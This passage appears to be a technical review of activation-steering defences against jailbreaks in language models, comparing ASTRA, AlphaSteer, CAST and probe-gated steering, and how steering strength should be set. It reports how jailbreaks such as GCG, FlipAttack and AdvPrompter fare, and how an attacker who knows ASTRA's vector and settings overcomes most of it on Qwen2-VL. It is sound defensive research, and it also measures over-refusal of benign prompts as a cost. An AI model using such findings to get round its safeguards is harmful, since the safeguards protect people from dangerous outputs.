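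To find that direction, the researchers made 16 attacked images. For each image, they hid a random set of image tokens, recorded how likely the model was to begin its answer with "Sure", and repeated this 96 times with different random sets. They then fitted a linear model to these probabilities to estimate how much each token contributed to the jailbreak. The steering vector v is the average difference between activations with and without the 15 most influential tokens.

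The simplest way to set the strength would be to use the cosine between h and v, replacing negative values with zero. But activations tend to cluster far from the origin, so they all make similar angles with v. ASTRA therefore measures the angle from a centre activation h₀:

h' = h − α max(0, |h| cos θ) v / |v|

where θ is the angle between h − h₀ and v. Suppose v = (0, 1) and h₀ = (3, 4), with a benign activation at (4, 3) and an attacked one at (4, 5). Measured from the origin, their cosines with v are 0.6 and 0.78, so both would get a push. Measured from the centre, they are −0.71 and 0.71, and only the attacked activation gets one.

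The centre determines which activations ASTRA leaves unchanged. Wang and colleagues computed it from only 21 ordinary images, pairing each with the question "What is the image about?" and averaging the activations of the tokens the model generated. ASTRA likewise steers only generated tokens.

ASTRA applies exactly zero push on one side of the centre and a graded push on the other, but the graded push is not the smallest sufficient one. In the example, a push of 1 would bring the attacked activation level with the centre along v, but with α = 1 the formula gives 4.5, because it multiplies the cosine by the length of h instead of the length of h − h₀. The researchers chose values of α from 5 to 15 on validation data to balance safety and usefulness.

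The table gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded with the smallest of the four image alterations tested. In the last column, the attacker knew the steering vector, the centre and the strength.

| Model | Undefended | Constant refusal vector | ASTRA | ASTRA, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 44.6 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.3 | 29.1 | 6.1 | 58.2 |
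| LLaVA-v1.5 | 51.8 | 23.6 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

On Qwen2-VL, measuring angles from the origin instead of the centre raised the attack success rate from 6.1% to 50.0%, so the centre accounts for most of ASTRA's effect on that model. The informed attacker also overcame most of the defence on Qwen2-VL. The vector also partly worked against text jailbreaks, reducing GCG's success rate from 81.8% to 30.9% on Qwen2-VL, from 58.2% to 9.1% on MiniGPT-4 and from 92.7% to 14.6% on LLaVA-v1.5.

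The steering did little harm to ordinary use. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by about two points at most, and compliance with XSTest's safe prompts stayed the same or rose by less than a point. But Wang and colleagues measured that compliance by phrase-matching, which is unreliable.

An attack can also fail without the model refusing. In one published example, a user asked LLaVA for a plan to manipulate stock prices, and the steered model described a lizard in the picture instead. This response is safe, but it doesn't make clear to the user that the model has declined.

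### AlphaSteer's learned map

AlphaSteer has no explicit threshold or gate. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed steering vector with a matrix Δ that turns each activation into its own push:

h' = h + λΔh

The matrix should map benign activations to nearly zero and harmful ones to the refusal vector r. The global strength λ is set by hand for each model.

For the benign half, they collected activations from about 14,000 benign prompts, ranked the directions in activation space by how strongly those activations use them, and kept the 60% used least. A matrix P removes the part of an activation outside these directions. Δ has the form MP, so whatever P removes can't affect the push. The method calls this step the null-space constraint, because the directions that benign activations don't use at all are their null space. Real activations use nearly every direction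 a little, which is why they used the 60% cut-off. On Llama-3.1-8B, the removed directions hold about 96% to 99% of the squared length of benign test activations, so the push on a benign prompt is small but not exactly zero.

For the harmful half, they chose the M that minimises

Σ |MPh − r|² + β|MP|²

where the sum runs over 2,000 harmful prompts and β penalises large entries in the map. The minimum has an exact formula, and fitting took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for training the model to refuse on the same amount of data.

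The result is simpler than a matrix suggests. Every harmful prompt has the same target r, and any output at right angles to r would increase the error or the penalty without any benefit. The best map therefore always points along r, which means that

Δh = (a·h) r

for some fixed vector a. AlphaSteer is equivalent to adding an ordinary refusal vector with strength λ(a·h). The strength is a linear score like a probe's, without the constant b, fitted to be near 1 on harmful prompts and near 0 on benign ones. It has no upper limit and can go below zero. Sheng and colleagues don't describe the method this way, but it follows from their formula.

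This also shows that AlphaSteer's target is the same full push for every harmful prompt and none for benign ones, as an ideal switch would deliver, rather than a just sufficient push. Intermediate strengths occur where the linear score can't match that target exactly.

Each cell in the next table gives the average percentage of jailbreaks refused over seven attacks, compliance with XSTest's safe prompts, and accuracy on 100 GSM8K arithmetic problems.

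| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.4 / 92.4 / 81 | 20.6 / 97.2 / 96 | 24.7 / 82.0 / 79 |
| Constant r | 100 / 4.0 / 65 | 100 / 71.6 / 1 | 99.4 / 6.0 / 0 |
| CAST | 80.6 / 90.0 / 0 | 67.3 / 93.6 / 0 | 73.0 / 76.4 / 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 91.2 / 84 | 97.3 / 95.6 / 95 | 98.2 / 79.2 / 79 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all the protection of constant steering and lost at most three points of XSTest compliance. A more carefully tuned constant would probably have done less damage than the one in the table. AlphaSteer's training data included none of the seven kinds of attack, and Sheng and colleagues also removed the test questions from it. But XSTest is an easy test of over-refusal, and *PatchBench* is a harder one.

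CAST's score of zero on arithmetic matches what Kwon and colleagues found, so the failure is not peculiar to one setup. AlphaSteer's training data included mathematics, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but it still scored 84%, 91% and 78% on GSM8K when trained without mathematics.

AlphaSteer's refusal rate still depends heavily on the global strength, λ. FlipAttack is a family of jailbreaks that reverse the order of characters or words. Against one version, Llama refused 2% of requests at λ = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at the default of 0.5. Against AdvPrompter, which uses a language model to write misleading endings for requests, Llama refused 99% at a strength of just 0.1. Since AlphaSteer steers all harmful prompts by roughly the same amount, the operator has to set λ high enough for the hardest attacks. An attacker with full access to the steered Llama model succeeded less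 often than ASTRA's results might suggest. The model still refused 95.5% of prompts after 200 steps of GCG optimisation.

### Whether a lower probe score changes behaviour

MERA's formula guarantees that the probe's score meets the limit, but not that the model behaves differently. A probe can detect a property that accompanies a behaviour without helping to cause it. Moving the activation along w then changes the probe's score but little else.

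In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe could recognise one kind of reasoning failure with 71.6% balanced accuracy, but none of 29 settings of constant steering corrected it. The failure direction overlapped by 85% to 88% with computation that the task needed, so steering against it may have disrupted that computation too. The study didn't test MERA's rule, but a better strength can't help much if the direction is wrong.

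Sadeghi and Becker also found that probes transferred between models better than steering vectors did. A probe from another model kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance performance of the model's own probe. A steering vector from another model produced only 30% to 79% of the extra abstentions that the model's own vector did.

Steering that works at first can lose its effect partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic, and it sometimes interrupted itself and returned to the original question while the steering was still active. Steering that is only just sufficient at the start of an answer leaves no margin for this kind of recovery.

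However, some readable directions do control behaviour, so the objection doesn't apply to every direction. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B along a confidence direction changed its abstention rate from 66.5% at the low-confidence end to 7.0% at the high-confidence end. This experiment measured abstention, not refusal of harmful requests.

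MERA's calibration step accepts a limit only after steering has improved real answers. A version for refusal could check refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts instead. This protects against a useless direction on average, but it can't guarantee that each intervention is sufficient.

One can also use the probe only to choose which prompts to steer, and steer them with a separately tested vector. Sadeghi and Becker compared this with constant steering at a strength that caused as many needless abstentions on questions the models had right. Probe-gated steering raised the rate of wanted abstentions more in all three models, by 29, 25, and 17 percentage points, compared with 25, 12, and 15 for constant steering.

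### Overfitting to small datasets

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues object that AlphaSteer has too many parameters for small datasets. A matrix for Llama's 4,096-entry activations has about 16.8 million entries per layer, whereas DSAS reduces each activation to five numbers before fitting its probe.

The problem is smaller than the size of the matrix suggests. Because the map always points along r, the fit determines only the 4,096 entries of a, as many as an ordinary linear probe on the full activation. But AlphaSteer also has to estimate which directions benign prompts use, which takes a lot of data. With 1,000 benign prompts, at least three-quarters of the 4,096 directions will look unused because there are too few prompts to cover them. New benign prompts will use some of those directions and be steered unnecessarily.

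Sheng and colleagues' test results fit this explanation. Cutting the benign set from 14,000 prompts to 3,000 lowered Llama's average score on four tests of ordinary use from 67.3 to 52.9, while its defence against jailbreaks held up. With 1,000 prompts, it refused 99.7% of jailbreaks but did even worse on ordinary use. Even with the full dataset, replacing the linear map with a small neural network, which is more flexible, lowered compliance on XSTest from 91.2% to 63.6%. They also attribute this drop to overfitting.

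In the toxicity comparison by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, AlphaSteer scored 11.4%, 6.9% and 16.3%, and beat constant CAA only on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is consistent with overfitting but doesn't establish it, because AlphaSteer was designed for refusal. For an operator with a few dozen examples, the five-number probe is the safer choice. AlphaSteer becomes practical with several thousand benign prompts that resemble the service's real traffic. Such prompts are usually much easier to collect than harmful ones.

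## Does partial steering have a useful partial effect?

When a probe score or projection sets the steering strength, many prompts get only a fraction of the full strength. At half strength, the model might hedge, for example by answering with warnings or leaving out the dangerous part. It might refuse about half the time when a user repeats the same prompt. Or it might answer exactly as it would without steering, because half strength is too weak to trigger a refusal on that prompt.

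### One prompt and the average over many

A refusal rate over many prompts doesn't distinguish the last two cases. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts at half strength. It might have an even chance of refusing each prompt, or it might always refuse the same 50 and never refuse the rest. Running each prompt several times at the same strength would show which is happening.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for how a response changes with strength. Applied to refusal, with P as the probability that the model refuses, it is

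ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + kα

where b is the value without steering and k is the prompt's sensitivity to it. P reaches 50% at α = −b/k. With b = −4 and k = 8, that point is α = 0.5, and P is 12% at α = 0.25 and 88% at 0.75. With b = −20 and k = 40, the halfway point is the same, but P jumps from under 0.01% to over 99.99% between those two strengths. The formula therefore allows both gradual responses and sudden tipping points.

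Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about whether Llama-3.1-8B would say things typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic one. With an added term for examples in the prompt, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out data. Between strengths of −1 and 1, the response was close to linear, so halving the strength roughly halved the effect. But the data were averages over many questions, and the formula fits averages better than it fits raw data. The behaviour tested was also only a one-word answer.

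A refusal spans many tokens, but the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses. Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors trained on the first 64 tokens of each response worked much better than vectors trained on all 512, probably because refusals appear early. If so, steering that gives a 50% chance of a refusing opening would produce complete refusals in half the runs rather than partial refusals in all of them. Many experiments also use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, so a gradual change in probability produces a sudden change in the output.

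Refusing half the time is also weak protection. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of refusal, someone who sends the same harmful request five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one answer.

### Refusal rates at increasing strength

Joad and colleagues measured refusal at several steering strengths on 200 prompts in four groups of 50: harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, benign prompts that it refused, and benign prompts that it answered. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each steered response as a refusal or not. The table gives the percentages of harmful and benign prompts that the model refused when steered along a general safety direction.

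| Model | Strength | Harmful refused | Benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 44 | 26 |
| | 0.25 | 46 | 26 |
| | 0.5 | 49 | 29 |
| | 0.75 | 57 | 32 |
| | 1.0 | 58 | 31 |
| | 2.5 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 95 | 25 |
| | 30 | 97 | 59 |
| | 60 | 100 | 99 |
| | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Llama barely responds to steering at strengths up to 0.5, where none of the paper's 11 directions moved either rate by more than five points. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which measures how strongly individual sparse-autoencoder features affect refusal, counts only a rise of at least 10 points as a change in behaviour, because rewording the prompts alone moved the rate by 3 or 4. Most of the effect on Llama comes somewhere between 1.0 and 2.5, but the researchers tested no strengths in between. If a gate multiplies a full strength of 2.5 by a probe's probability, a prompt at 0.2 would be steered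 at 0.5, which would do almost nothing, and a prompt at 0.4 would be steered at only 1.0.

On Gemma, the refusal rate on harmful prompts is already near its ceiling at a strength of 10, and nearly all of the increase beyond that is in refusals of benign prompts. If an operator set the full strength to 100, a prompt with a probability of 0.3 would get a push of 30, at which Gemma refused 59% of benign prompts. The choice of full strength can therefore matter more than the shape of the gate. Joad and colleagues' rule for tuning the constant should also have selected a strength of 10, because 10 of the 11 directions already reached 90% refusal of harmful prompts at that strength. They used 100 for their main results, which makes constant steering look worse than it would at 10.

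The starting levels are less reliable than the changes. Each unsteered model was meant to refuse half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones, but Llama's measured rates were 44% and 26%. Those rates imply an accuracy of 59%, but the paper reports 71%. For Gemma, the paper gives only the intended 50%. Gemma probably didn't consistently refuse the benign prompts selected as ones it refused. If it had started at 50%, a small push towards refusal would have halved its refusals of benign prompts, which is hard to believe.

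AlphaSteer's results on one version of FlipAttack show a clearer tipping point. Nearly all of the rise in refusals came as steering increased from 80% to 100% of the default strength. The prompts must have needed similar strengths to trigger refusal, so even a gate value of 0.8 would have produced almost none of that rise.

Too much steering can also reduce refusal. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two small Qwen3 models' refusal rates on unsafe requests peaked at steering strengths of about 0.3 to 0.5 and fell almost to zero at higher ones, probably because the steering disrupted the models' processing. The peak was 90% to 95% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 40% to 77% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Joad and colleagues got similarly uneven results when they steered Llama along a sparse-autoencoder direction for crime. At the highest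 strength, Llama refused 98% of benign prompts but only 59% of harmful ones. If full strength is past the peak, half strength may well produce more refusals.

### Why a hedge might appear and disappear

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived how steering changes next-token probabilities in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in texts that show the target behaviour minus its average in texts that don't.

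Suppose a model can begin its answer with "Sure", "Generally" or "Sorry", with unsteered probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and M values of 0, 2 and 4. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the paper's formula.

| Strength | "Sure" | "Generally" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| 1.0 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 1.5 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% |
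| 2.0 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

The probability of the hedging word "Generally" rises to a peak of about 32% near a strength of 1.1, then falls as the refusal becomes more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability rises and then falls in this way, except for the tokens with the highest and lowest M. "Generally" is never the most likely word in this example, so greedy decoding would switch directly from "Sure" to "Sorry" at about 1.13, while sampling would sometimes produce the hedge at intermediate strengths.

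The researchers found the same bumps in real models. The peak's position varied with the context, which they take as a reason to set strength separately for each prompt. A judge model also checked 32 sampled answers to each of 12 prompts for the target concept. The share of answers showing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. Their experiments covered 11 models and 12 concepts, such as joy and evil, but not refusal. At very high strengths, the next-token probabilities no longer depended on the prompt, which may help explain the collapse in the Qwen3 models.

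Joad and colleagues counted every response as either a refusal or an answer, so their curves can't show whether partial steering produces more hedges. When three of the researchers labelled responses to XSTest by hand, they disagreed on 49 of 450. The disputed responses included requests for clarification and partial help after a disclaimer, which WildGuard classified as refusals.

An operator who wants a softer response might do better to change the steering direction than its strength. Under full-strength steering along a direction built from incomplete requests, Gemma treated the request as unclear in 76% of its refusals. Most of the safety directions produced ethical or legal objections instead.

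### Inputs that respond in the wrong direction

Weaker steering isn't useful on an input if it has the opposite of the intended effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how steering affected individual inputs in 40 multiple-choice datasets. For each input, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the model's preference for the target answer over the alternative. The slope was often negative, meaning that steering towards the target answer made the model favour it less. In several datasets, this happened for almost half the inputs.

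Part of the variation came from the test format. In some datasets, the slope depended heavily on whether the target answer was option A or B, or "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these answers when building the vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether adding a fixed vector is the wrong operation for some of the ways models represent behaviours.

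Setting the strength for each input seems to help. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) draws several candidate strengths from a bell curve whose centre and width depend on how similar the prompt is to the steering vector, then tests each candidate's effect on the model's answer. In one dataset, 72.6% of inputs moved the right way, about 31 percentage points more than with ordinary steering. But trying strengths from a fixed range, without using similarity, produced about 19 points of that gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from testing several strengths, which requires knowing which answer is wanted.

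Steering seems to work more reliably for refusal than for most of the behaviours Tan and colleagues studied. Joad and colleagues reached refusal rates close to 100% for both harmful and benign prompts by steering along their safety directions, so very few prompts resisted strong enough steering. At low strengths, steering towards refusal could still make some prompts less likely to be refused, which an average would hide.

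### A cost model for intermediate strengths

An intermediate strength can be the best choice even if it never produces a hedge, but only under certain costs. The following model is an illustration and doesn't come from any published study. Let answering a harmful request cost 4 and refusing a benign one cost 1. Let p be the probability that the prompt is harmful and a the strength, from 0 to 1. Suppose first that the probability of refusal is equal to a. The expected cost is then

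4p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a = 4p + (1 − 5p)a

This is again a straight line, so no steering is best when p is below 0.2 and full steering is best when p is above 0.2. A smooth response to strength therefore doesn't justify a graded gate by itself, because a switch with a threshold of 0.2 does at least as well as any other rule.

Now add a cost of a² for damage to the response. The expected cost becomes

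4p + (1 − 5p)a + a²

Its slope is 1 − 5p + 2a, which is zero at

a = (5p − 1) / 2

Negative values become 0 and values above 1 become 1. The best strength is therefore zero up to p = 0.2, rises linearly to full strength at p = 0.6, and stays there. MERA's rule also starts at zero and then rises in proportion, but it has no upper limit and uses a probe's raw score.

The ramp improves only slightly on a switch. With the damage term, the best switch turns on at p = 0.4. There, the loss is 1.6 with the switch either on or off, and 1.35 at half strength. If the values of p were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss would be 1.10 with the switch and about 1.07 with the ramp, a reduction of 3%. The reduction would be even smaller with a probe that gave mostly very high or very low probabilities.

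Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for small steering strengths, the loss in next-token prediction grows with the square of the strength, and they found the same pattern on a million tokens of web text. This supports the a² term at small strengths. At high strengths the loss levelled off, so a² probably exaggerates the damage there.

The case for the ramp also depends on what counts as damage. The a² term applies to refusals as well as answers, but a clumsy refusal may do little harm. If damage matters only when the model answers, the added penalty becomes a²(1 − a), which is zero at both ends and positive in between, so a switch is best again. The ramp is therefore better only if strong steering does damage even when the model refuses, for instance by garbling the text or affecting later turns of the conversation.

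### Prompts with different required doses

The assumption that refusal probability equals strength also fits a group of prompts where each switches abruptly from compliance to refusal at its own dose. If these doses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.3 makes the model refuse 30% of the prompts. The calculation above is unchanged if the operator knows nothing about the individual doses.

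Partial steering can save more when the required dose is known. Suppose a prompt has p = 0.4 and a required dose of 0.5. Without steering, the expected loss is 1.6. Full strength guarantees a refusal, but the damage brings the expected loss to 1.6 as well. A strength of 0.5 guarantees the same refusal with a quarter of the damage, for an expected loss of 0.85. A lower strength damages the answer without causing a refusal. The saving of 0.75 is three times what half strength saved at p = 0.4 in the smooth case.

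Even without the damage term, an intermediate strength can be better or worse than a switch, depending on the doses. The table shows the average penalty per prompt for two prompts with the same score, one harmful and one benign, under the original penalties of 4 and 1.

| Required doses | No steering | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 0.4, benign 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful 0.8, benign 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

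Half-strength steering gets both prompts right in the top row, but in the bottom row it gets both wrong and does worse than not steering.

Harmful prompts can need either less or more steering than benign ones to trigger a refusal. In Joad and colleagues' Gemma test, most harmful prompts tipped into refusal at a strength of 10 or less, while most benign ones needed more, so a moderate constant strength separated them fairly well without a gate. But on Llama, AdaSteer's measurements showed that some jailbreaks lie further from refusal than benign prompts with alarming words, which resembles the bottom row. A graded gate then has to steer the jailbreaks more strongly than the benign prompts, so its score has to predict how much steering a prompt needs as well as whether it is harmful.

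A probe's probability of harm doesn't necessarily match the amount of steering a request needs. A plainly worded harmful request can have a high probability but need very little steering, because the model was about to refuse anyway, while a jailbreak can have a middling probability and need a lot. A gate that follows the probability would steer the plain request strongly for no benefit and the jailbreak too weakly to make the model refuse.

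### Whether direction limits selectivity more than strength

A better choice of strength may not help much if refusals of harmful requests and refusals of benign ones need steering in different directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. The benign requests were legitimate tasks on sensitive text, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or translating a similar question.

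They found that the harmful-refusal direction was much the same across tasks, while the over-refusal direction changed with the task and only partly overlapped with the harmful-refusal direction. At layer 17, the cosine similarity between the harmful-refusal direction and the average over-refusal direction was 0.41.

They then tried to reduce over-refusal by ablation, which removes the part of every activation that lies along the general refusal direction. The next table compares ablation with a method that steers within patterns specific to each task.

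| Refusals | Before | General ablation | Task-specific steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |
| Benign tasks | 55% | 25% | 0% |

General ablation lowered correct refusal by 45 points and over-refusal by only 30. The task-specific method eliminated over-refusal but also lowered correct refusal by 35 points. The samples were small, with 48 over-refusals from two tasks, and each result comes from a single run. Some operators would also dispute the labels, since one of the tasks labeled benign is translating a question about making chlorine gas at home.

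Joad and colleagues found that all 11 of their directions produced much the same trade-off, but they derived each one by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with benign prompts that it answered. When they compared refused and answered benign prompts instead, the resulting direction was almost at right angles to the usual one, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.10. Their finding therefore covers different versions of the harmful-refusal direction and provides little evidence about steering along an over-refusal direction, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the results above.

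Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal needs task-specific steering. Their comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the better method also used information about the task. If a score correctly identifies harmful and benign prompts, the operator can use a single direction to steer the harmful ones towards refusal and the benign ones away from it. Only a better direction can help if the score doesn't distinguish them.

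AdaSteer is evidence that steering along a single direction can work well. It steers only along the refusal direction, yet on Llama it reduced over-refusal while greatly improving the defence against jailbreaks. General ablation applies the same operation to every prompt, so its poor selectivity may come as much from not using a score as from the direction itself.

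## What should the score-to-strength mapping be fitted to?

Researchers have to fit the score-to-strength mapping to something they can measure. The methods described so far use four different targets.

| Target | Data needed | What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required dose | Each prompt run at several strengths | Whether the prompt should be refused | AdaSteer |
| Probability of harm | Labelled prompts, without steering | How much steering the prompt needs | DSAS |
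| Classification threshold | Labelled prompts, without steering | How much steering the prompt needs, and how close its score is to the threshold | CAST |
| Final behaviour | Judged answers for every candidate mapping | Which part of the mapping caused a failure | MERA's calibration step |

Operators care about final behaviour, but fitting the mapping to it takes the most work because every change to the mapping requires a new set of steered answers. The other three targets are substitutes that need less work, and each can fail differently.

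### Equal confidence, different doses

Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts the same 0.9 probability of harm. One is a plain request for a phishing email, which the model refuses once the steering strength reaches 0.5. The other hides the same request in a role-play script, and the model refuses it only at 1.5 or above. A gate that multiplies a full strength of 1 by the probability steers both at 0.9, so the model refuses the first and answers the second.

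Raising the full strength to 1.67 gives both prompts a strength of 1.5, which is enough for the second but three times what the first needs. No other curve fixes this, because any function of the probability alone gives the two harmful prompts the same strength. Giving them different strengths requires a second measurement that predicts the strength each prompt needs, such as position along the refusal direction.

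A threshold's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well steering will work. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues ran CAST's grid search on toxicity data, the best F1 was about 73% on both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. With those thresholds, CAST reduced toxicity by 55% on Qwen but only 24% on Gemma, where it seldom applied steering. A constant vector reduced Gemma's toxicity by 76%, so the model was not hard to steer.

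F1 can hide this difference because it combines two error rates. A gate with 60% recall and 93% precision has an F1 of about 73%, and so does one with 95% recall and 59% precision. The first misses 40% of the harmful prompts, and stronger steering can't help with those because the gate stays closed. On balanced data, even a gate that always opened would have an F1 of 67%.

### Required doses as data

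Fitting strength to recorded doses avoids the problem with the two phishing prompts, but the recorded doses are imprecise. Suppose a researcher tries strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. If the model answers a prompt at 1 and refuses it at 1.5, the dose lies between the two. Recording it as 1.5 overstates it by about 0.25 on average, a small error that favors refusal.

A prompt that the model still answers at strength 2 is a bigger problem because it has no recorded dose. Zhao and colleagues don't explain in the main text of the AdaSteer paper how they handled such prompts. Leaving them out excludes the prompts that would need the highest doses, which lowers the fitted line.

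The next table shows this with five invented prompts. Those at distances 3 and 5 need a strength above 2, so the model never refuses them in the experiment. The last three columns give the strengths from three straight lines fitted by least squares.

| Distance from refusal | True dose | Line through all true doses | Never-flipped prompts dropped | Never-flipped prompts recorded as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
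| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.15 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.70 | 1.21 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.80 | 1.86 | 2.10 |

Dropping the two prompts barely changes the fitted line at distance 1 but lowers it by about a third at distance 5, where the hardest jailbreaks would be. Recording them at the highest strength tried reverses only part of that drop.

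Even the line fitted to all the true doses sets the dose too low for two of the five prompts. A least-squares line estimates the average dose needed at each position, so roughly half of all prompts will need more. An operator who wants 90% of harmful prompts refused needs to fit the line to the 90th percentile of the needed dose at each position instead.

The choice of prompts also biases the fit. Zhao and colleagues fitted the refusal line to harmful prompts that the model had answered. Near the point of refusal, the model already refuses most harmful prompts, so those left in the sample need unusually strong steering for their position. This raises the line at the near end, while dropping prompts that never flip lowers it at the far end. Both errors flatten the slope, so the fitted strength varies too little with position. In a noisy sample, the slope could come out with the wrong sign.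 This may partly explain the reversed slope that *PatchBench* found on Mistral-7B, though other explanations are possible.

Statisticians have a standard remedy, which is to use what each prompt does reveal. Assume that doses at position x follow a bell curve with mean a + bx and standard deviation σ, and let F(d) be the probability that a dose is at most d. Each prompt then contributes one of these probabilities:

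- F(u) − F(l), if the model answers at strength l and refuses at the next strength u
- 1 − F(m), if the model still answers at the highest strength m
- F(0), if the model refuses without steering

The fitted a, b and σ are the values that maximize the product of these probabilities. The 90th percentile of the dose is then a + bx + 1.28σ. The method uses every harmful prompt, including those the model already refuses, but it relies on the assumed bell curve to estimate how far above m the doses lie for prompts that never flip.

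Some prompts may have no dose, meaning no steering strength makes the model refuse them. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses a similar rule, choosing the smallest strength at which a prompt's images reach a target average reward. In that method, the average reward can't fall as strength rises, and the proof that the rule changes the model's output as little as possible applies only if some finite strength reaches the target. Refusal steering doesn't guarantee either condition. The two small Qwen3 models mentioned earlier refused less once steering became too strong, so a prompt that is still answered at strength 2 might produce garbled text at 3 and never a refusal. A researcher should count such prompts separately instead of treating them as having very high doses.

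Doses also need a common unit. *Genesis Steering* (2026) tested several difference-of-means vectors and measured the lowest dose of each that flipped the median prompt's response. On Llama-3.1-8B and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the coefficient ranged from 0.87 to 2.49. Most of that spread came from the vectors' lengths, which ranged from 2.4 to 5.4, and the doses varied much less when measured as distances in activation space. A line fitted with one vector therefore needs rescaling for use with another.

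### The shape of the mapping

AdaSteer's fitted lines are affine (a constant plus a multiple of the score). DSAS uses a sigmoid, or logistic curve. A third option is a ramp, which follows a straight line between a floor of zero and a ceiling. The table compares the three, with constants chosen so that they have the same value and slope at a raw score of 0.

| Raw score s | Affine: 1 + 0.5s | Sigmoid: 2 / (1 + e^−s) | Ramp from 0 to 2 |
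|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −2.00 | 0.005 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.995 | 2.00 |

The mapping shapes nearly coincide in the middle of the score range, where most of the fitting data lie, so a good fit there gives little reason to prefer one shape over another. They differ at extreme scores, where there are few examples to fit.

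An affine mapping is unbounded and can change sign. On Llama, the ReNeLLM jailbreaks had the most extreme average harmfulness position of any group, and AdaSteer gave them an average compliance coefficient of −0.11. This helped because the negative sign turned a push towards answering into a push towards refusal. A sign change in the refusal term would make the model more likely to answer a harmful prompt.

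Very high strengths are a problem too. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits and writing styles, and found that a trait's expression rises with the coefficient and then falls. An affine mapping could give an unusual prompt a coefficient past that peak.

The sigmoid and the ramp both have a ceiling, so they treat all very high scores about the same. With the sigmoid in the table, raw scores of 3 and 6 get strengths of 1.91 and 2.00, so a jailbreak that needs 2.5 gets too little however high its score. Unlike the sigmoid, the ramp reaches exactly zero, which leaves clearly benign prompts unchanged. For refusal, a ramp is probably the best default, with its ceiling set below the strength at which answers start to break down.

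An operator who wants more steering overall can raise the maximum strength or shift the curve so that steering starts at lower scores. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared the two on Qwen2.5-1.5B, shifting the curve by giving toxic examples more weight when they trained the probe. Raising the maximum strength gave a better trade-off between toxicity and capability. Shifting the curve may have done worse because it adds the most steering at middling scores, where the probe is least certain.

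### Why temperature matters only to a graded gate

Temperature scaling is a common way to calibrate a probe. It divides the raw score by a constant T before applying the logistic function, which moves the probabilities toward 0.5 if T is above 1 and toward 0 or 1 if T is below 1. The order of the scores stays the same.

For the DSAS probes on Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature T was 1.70. Dividing a raw score of 2.2 by this T lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.78. With a global strength of 2, the applied steering strength falls from 1.80 to 1.57. If the prompt needs a strength of 1.7 to trigger a refusal, the model would refuse it before scaling and answer it afterwards, even though scaling improved the calibration error by only about a point.

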